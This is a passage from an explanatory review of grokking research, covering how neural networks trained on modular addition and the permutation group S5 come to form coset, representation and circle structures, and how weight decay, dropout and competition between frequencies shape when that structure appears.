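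The clusters cannot be perfect, though, because identical output rows would give ten answers the same score. Nor do they follow just from storing complete matrices. If every entry of $\rho(c)$ had equal weight in the output rows, the squared distance between the rows for $c$ and $c'$ would be proportional to

$$2\big(\text{size of }\rho-\operatorname{tr}\rho(c^{-1}c')\big).$$

The trace is the same for all 15 permutations that swap two separate pairs of objects, but $H$ contains only five of them, so each row would be exactly as close to ten rows outside its cluster as to five inside it. Either Power and colleagues' network gave some entries more weight than others, or t-SNE picked one of several equally good groupings.

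### A joint account

Wu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two explanations by working out which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on S5. Their account relies on a small set of vectors that the matrices $\rho(g)$ only rearrange, such as the five corners in the standard representation. Each neuron has two vectors $s$ and $t$ from this set, and all the neurons in a circuit share another vector $u$. Up to scale, the weights are:

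$$\text{left: } s^\top\rho(a)u, \qquad \text{right: } -u^\top\rho(b)t, \qquad \text{output: } -s^\top\rho(c)t .$$

The neuron that tests for a move from place 4 to place 0 fits this pattern. Here $s$ is corner 0, $t$ is corner 4, and $v_i$ measures how far corner $i$ lies in the direction of $u$. The left part is constant on cosets because it depends only on which corner $a$ sends to corner 0, and it belongs to a single irreducible representation. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form.

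Adding up the neurons for all pairs $(s,t)$ gives a score that depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$. For the standard representation, they proved that the score is highest when this product is the identity, which happens when $c$ is the correct answer, $ab$. This fills the gap in the matrix account, and it also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than the other one of size 4. The smallest suitable set contains five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

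Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by building an idealized version of each network and calculating how far the real scores could differ from it. This gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every question. The minimum was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but zero for roughly half. Many of the failures had visible causes, such as missing pairs or a $u$ that varied between neurons. The coset description alone gave no guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge they may have translated it too pessimistically.

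They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained on addition mod 53, a group with no nontrivial subgroups to provide cosets. Reversing one sign again reduced accuracy to zero, and taking the absolute value again lowered the loss. These interventions are therefore weak evidence that the networks use cosets in particular. The joint account has better support, but only for about half of the S5 networks, and 78% of the A5 networks departed from it.

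### From one hidden layer to transformers

Later work has mostly built on the representation account. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, extended it from products to longer expressions in two elements and their inverses. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, treat the coset and matrix accounts as reconciled. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on S5, and a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared size ended up in the 16 dimensions of one size-4 representation, the one that the coset circuit uses. When they restricted embeddings to chosen subspaces, networks limited to a partial coset basis never generalized, while a full coset construction that contained the whole representation worked as well as the representation itself. Transformers with one to twelve layers could also generalize when restricted to a complete representation,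 but Jeong and colleagues did not work out how they calculate the product.

None of these studies analysed the internals of the two-layer network behind Power and colleagues' S5 plot. The closest match, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), covers 20 two-layer transformers with the same width, number of attention heads and weight decay. In all 20, a large share of first-layer hidden neurons came to favour the same irreducible representation of S5. Sivasankar did not intervene on this structure, and in an earlier test on modular addition, deleting the corresponding neurons reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points. The measurements also exclude the output layer, where Power and colleagues saw the cosets.

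## How and when training produces the structure

A network's embeddings start as random numbers, and the network can memorize a table without putting them in any order. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explained why order appears anyway, using a model simple enough to analyse by hand. The model gives each number $x$ a trainable vector $E_x$, adds the vectors of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a small decoder network, which outputs the answer. The task is addition without a modulus.

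### Why equal answers attract

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so a decoder that outputs 14 for 6 + 8 also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. The embeddings of 5 and 9 then have the same midpoint as those of 6 and 8, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram, which may be flattened into a line.

When both sums are in the training set, training tends to create this parallelogram. The decoder could memorize two separate points with the same answer, but gradient descent moves the embeddings as well. Take a linear decoder, which turns a summed embedding $r$ into $Ar+b$, and train it with squared error. If $r$ and $r'$ have the same target $y$, then $r$ moves at the rate $-\eta A^\top(Ar+b-y)$, and $r'$ moves by the same rule. Subtracting one from the other removes the target:

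$$\frac{d(r-r')}{dt} = -\eta A^\top A\,(r-r').$$

The distance between the two sums can only shrink. Liu and colleagues used this to justify a simplified theory in which the embeddings move to form parallelograms and the decoder plays no part.

Parallelograms from training sums also imply others. With the numbers 0 to 5, training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives $E_3-E_0=E_4-E_1$, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives $E_4-E_1=E_5-E_2$. Together these give $E_0+E_5=E_2+E_3$, so a network trained on 0 + 5 can also compute 2 + 3. Including 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 in the training set forces all six embeddings onto one line with equal spacing. These seven sums, out of 21 possible, are enough to fix the embeddings, but the decoder still has to be trained on each total at least once.

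Liu and colleagues measured this order with a representation quality index:

$$\text{RQI} = \frac{\text{parallelograms present in the embeddings}}{\text{parallelograms that correct addition allows}}.$$

Equally spaced points on a line have an index of 1, and random points almost always have an index of 0. The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different addition problems, and the theory predicts that a random training set becomes likely to determine the whole line when it contains about 40% of them, or 22. The time real networks took to pass an index of 0.95 also changed abruptly at about that fraction. Above it, more data made the line form faster, just as Power and colleagues had found that more data made networks generalize faster.

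In one-dimensional embeddings, the parallelogram index predicted a network's accuracy well. With more dimensions, the index is too strict, because a decoder can ignore directions in which the embeddings are disordered.

The theory fits modular addition less well. If every pair with the same sum mod $p$ formed an exact parallelogram, each step from $E_x$ to $E_{x+1}$ would be the same vector $d$. Since $p$ steps return to the start, $pd=0$, so $d=0$ and all the embeddings would sit at one point. On a circle, the midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, as in the Pizza algorithm, but they don't coincide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of distance may need to depend on the decoder. Their calculation explains why training pulls together the representations of pairs with the same answer, but it does not derive the ring.

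They also tried permutations of three objects, replacing the vectors with matrices and the sum with a matrix product. The threshold rose to about half of the 36 products. But they built the matrix multiplication into the model, so this experiment can't explain why an ordinary network would learn to multiply matrices.

### When the circle becomes visible

To test the idea on a more realistic network, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition mod 53 and plotted its input embeddings during training. While the network had only memorized its training sums, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure. When it generalized perfectly, the embeddings formed a circle in their first two principal components.

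They cautioned that no projection is guaranteed to find structure that exists, so a shapeless plot can't establish that the structure is absent. In their own experiments, the network performed better when they projected earlier embeddings onto the principal components from the end of training than when they used the directions that had the most variance at the time. Some of the useful information was therefore in directions that an ordinary PCA plot would have left out.

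Part of the circle even appeared in the untrained embeddings when they were projected onto the final PCA axes. This is weaker evidence, because the embeddings had no weight decay and their random starting values were still present at the end. With only 53 points in 256 dimensions, PCA can tilt its axes towards chance patterns in those values that match the circle.

Nanda and colleagues could look for the circles directly, because they knew which five frequencies their network ended up using. They went back through training and measured the loss in two ways, once with only those frequencies in the scores and once with those frequencies deleted. They divided the run into three phases:

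| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, even with the five frequencies deleted |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Training and test loss stayed flat, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage, and keeping only them began to work better |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss fell suddenly, and so did the total size of the weights |

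By this account, the network was using the circles well before its accuracy jumped. The method relies on knowing which frequencies the network ends up using, but Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar curves when they deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the largest loss. Four more runs went through the same phases. They all finished memorizing after about 1,400 passes but reached the later phases at different times.

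This is consistent with the PCA plots, which depend on the circle's size relative to everything else in the embedding. For example, a circle might have a variance of 1 along each of its two directions, while leftovers from memorization have a variance of 2 along each of ten others. PCA then ranks the leftovers first, and the plot looks random. If weight decay halves the leftover weights, their variance falls to 0.5 and the plot shows the circle, even though the circle itself has not changed. A test that isolates the circle's frequency could have found it before and after the decay.

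Nanda and colleagues' results include both dates. They also measured how concentrated the input embedding was on a few frequencies, which is another way to compare the circles with the rest of the embedding. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when a PCA plot would be expected to change. Accuracy also reflects a comparison, because the network answers correctly only when the circles add more to the right answer's score than memorization adds to the wrong ones.

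### Recovering the answer early

A more drastic way to look for hidden structure is to rebuild the network from it. Swaroop (2026) did this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the sums mod 97. Each neuron has a list of input weights for $a$, another for $b$, and a list of output weights. In trained networks, most of these lists are waves, and the input waves are nearly square rather than smooth.

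Swaroop kept only the dominant frequency of each neuron and the phases of its three waves, which say where each wave starts. The rebuilt networks had perfect square waves for inputs and cosines for outputs, all with the same height. Some of the original networks had trained on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. The table gives average accuracy on unseen sums over 15 runs:

| Network | Original | Rebuilt |
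|---|---|---|
| Correct training data, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0% | 85.2% |
| Correct training data, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 30% wrong answers, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong answers, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 95.8% comes from networks that never grokked, measured at the end of long training, so the 85.2% figure is better evidence about what exists before grokking.

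The rebuilding also accounts for much of the accuracy, because it removes every weaker frequency and makes all the waves equally high, which training had not yet done. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy at the end of memorization was only 37% to 63%, depending on the share of wrong answers. But the same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, so the rebuilding still depends on information in the learned weights, and that information is in the phases. In well-structured neurons, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, which is the relation a neuron needs to favour the answer $a+b$.

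Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. This places the structure earlier than Nanda and colleagues did, since their network did not use its final frequencies during memorization. But the two measurements differ too much to compare directly. Nanda and colleagues kept the network's own weights and looked for five frequencies shared by the whole transformer, while Swaroop let each neuron keep its own frequency and corrected its size.

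### Whether the output layer comes first

Liu and colleagues plotted input embeddings, but Power and colleagues plotted output rows, and the two need not become orderly at the same time. Tan and colleagues argue that the output layer organizes first. If $P(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to answer $c$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector $h$ that enters the output layer is

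$$\nabla_h \text{loss} = \sum_c \big(P(c) - [c\text{ is correct}]\big)\,w_c ,$$

where the bracket is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. This is a weighted sum of output rows. Once the rows lie in a plane, all the corrections that training sends back lie in that plane too. If $h$ is roughly a linear function of $E_a+E_b$, the embeddings can then learn only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks whatever they have outside it.

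The output rows can reach this structure before the input embeddings do because every training equation sends a gradient to all of them, raising the correct answer's score and lowering the rest. An input embedding gets a gradient only from equations that contain its number. Tan and colleagues proved that, within the plane, spacing the output rows equally around a circle minimizes the loss, and that the best arrangement for the input embeddings is a matching circle.

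The proofs assume that the output layer is already two-dimensional, that every answer is equally common, that $h$ already points in nearly the same direction as the correct row, and that the modulus is prime. Tan and colleagues plotted the two circles at the end of training but did not track them over time. They cite earlier studies for the order itself, so their paper gives a reason to expect it but does not measure it.

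### What weight decay does after memorization

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the role of weight decay with a model that has two weights. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), which gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line of perfect fits to the point closest to zero, (1, 1), which gives 8 for 3 + 5. With less weight decay, the model fits its example more closely but takes longer to generalize.

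Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to that set, so it keeps the network close to the set but barely moves it along the set. Weight decay moves the network along the set in the direction that reduces the size of the weights fastest.

The proof covers smooth networks with enough weights to memorize all the training data, trained with squared error, infinitely small steps and a weight decay that approaches zero. It does not cover Power and colleagues' experiments, because most used a weight decay of 1 and their loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. In Musat's experiments with small ReLU networks on modular addition, the weights followed the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

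Pressure toward smaller weights leads to generalization only if the general rule needs smaller weights than memorization does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is usually true when there is enough data, because memorization needs larger weights with each added training example, while the circles do not. Several of their results fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the sums mod 113 generalized without a delay. Networks trained on 30% of the much smaller table mod 53 did not generalize with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5.

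A classifier with 97 unrelated answers would ideally place the rows of its output layer equally far apart, which takes 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues compared that arrangement with a circle, using rows of length 1 in both. At one typical scale of scores, the circle raises the loss by about 0.24. But the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along each independent direction, is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the equidistant rows. Weight decay penalizes this sum when a layer is the product of two matrices, and a penalty coefficient of about 0.003 is enough to give the circle the lower total of loss and penalty.

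Most networks use several circles, but this still gives a smaller sum than the alternative. Five equally large circles in separate planes would have a sum of about 31. The comparison covers only two arrangements, and it shows which has the smaller sum, not whether training will produce it.

### How frequencies compete

Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ gives a valid circle for a prime modulus, so neither the data nor weight decay favours a particular one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced the choice to the random starting weights. At the start, each neuron's weights are a mixture of all frequencies. Each frequency has a size and a misalignment, which is the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase. (The networks use the same input weights for both numbers, so twice the input phase is the sum that Swaroop's neurons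 matched.)

Training turns the phases until the misalignment disappears. The larger and better aligned a frequency is, the faster it grows, so one that starts out slightly ahead of the others in both respects comes to dominate the neuron. The proof requires neurons that square their input, very small starting weights and a training set that contains every sum, so there are no unseen sums for the network to grok. He et al. observed the same single-frequency neurons in ReLU networks.

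They then studied grokking experimentally, training on 75% of the sums mod 23 with a weight decay of 2. During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds. Afterwards, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the loss on unseen sums fell sharply. This is compatible with Swaroop's finding that the right phases are present early but obscured by weaker frequencies.

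In He and colleagues' networks, the total size of the weights was still growing when generalization began, but in Nanda and colleagues' network it was already falling during circuit formation. This difference is hard to explain by shrinking weights alone. Training can therefore improve the circles and remove leftover components at the same time, and whether the total grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

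The competition between frequencies suggests that Power and colleagues' step of 8 came from their network's random starting weights. But this competition takes place inside each neuron, so different neurons can settle on different frequencies. He and colleagues' 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, and Swaroop's were spread roughly evenly over all 48. Transformers usually keep only a few frequencies across the whole network, perhaps because all their neurons take their input from the same embedding. The theory does not cover this network-wide selection, which is needed for a plot with one clean ring.

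### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their main example, the division network that took nearly a million steps to generalize. But in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, removing weight decay prevented grokking. The damage from deleting circle frequencies also didn't increase as training went on, which suggests that the circles never formed.

Like weight decay, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can lead to grokking. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, all three runs grokked at each of two dropout rates, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not work. The dropout networks' embeddings were spread over many more frequencies, so a plot of them would probably be harder to read. Liu and colleagues found that strong dropout brought generalization forward to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

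Another possible substitute is a training instability called the slingshot, which Thilak and colleagues observed alongside grokking in runs without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that slingshots act as a hidden form of regularization, pushing the network towards simpler solutions. They saw strong slingshots in their two-layer transformers, which had the same number of layers as Power and colleagues' networks. But many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked with weight decay and no slingshots, so slingshots are not necessary for grokking.

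The division network also trained on random batches and ran for far longer than the standard 40,000 passes of Nanda and colleagues, who used all the training data at every step. Either difference could matter, and no experiment here tests them separately. Swaroop also notes that Gromov (2023) found periodic weights in ReLU networks trained on modular addition by plain gradient descent with no regularization. Weight decay reliably produces circles and makes them easier to see, but Gromov's result means it can't be the only cause.
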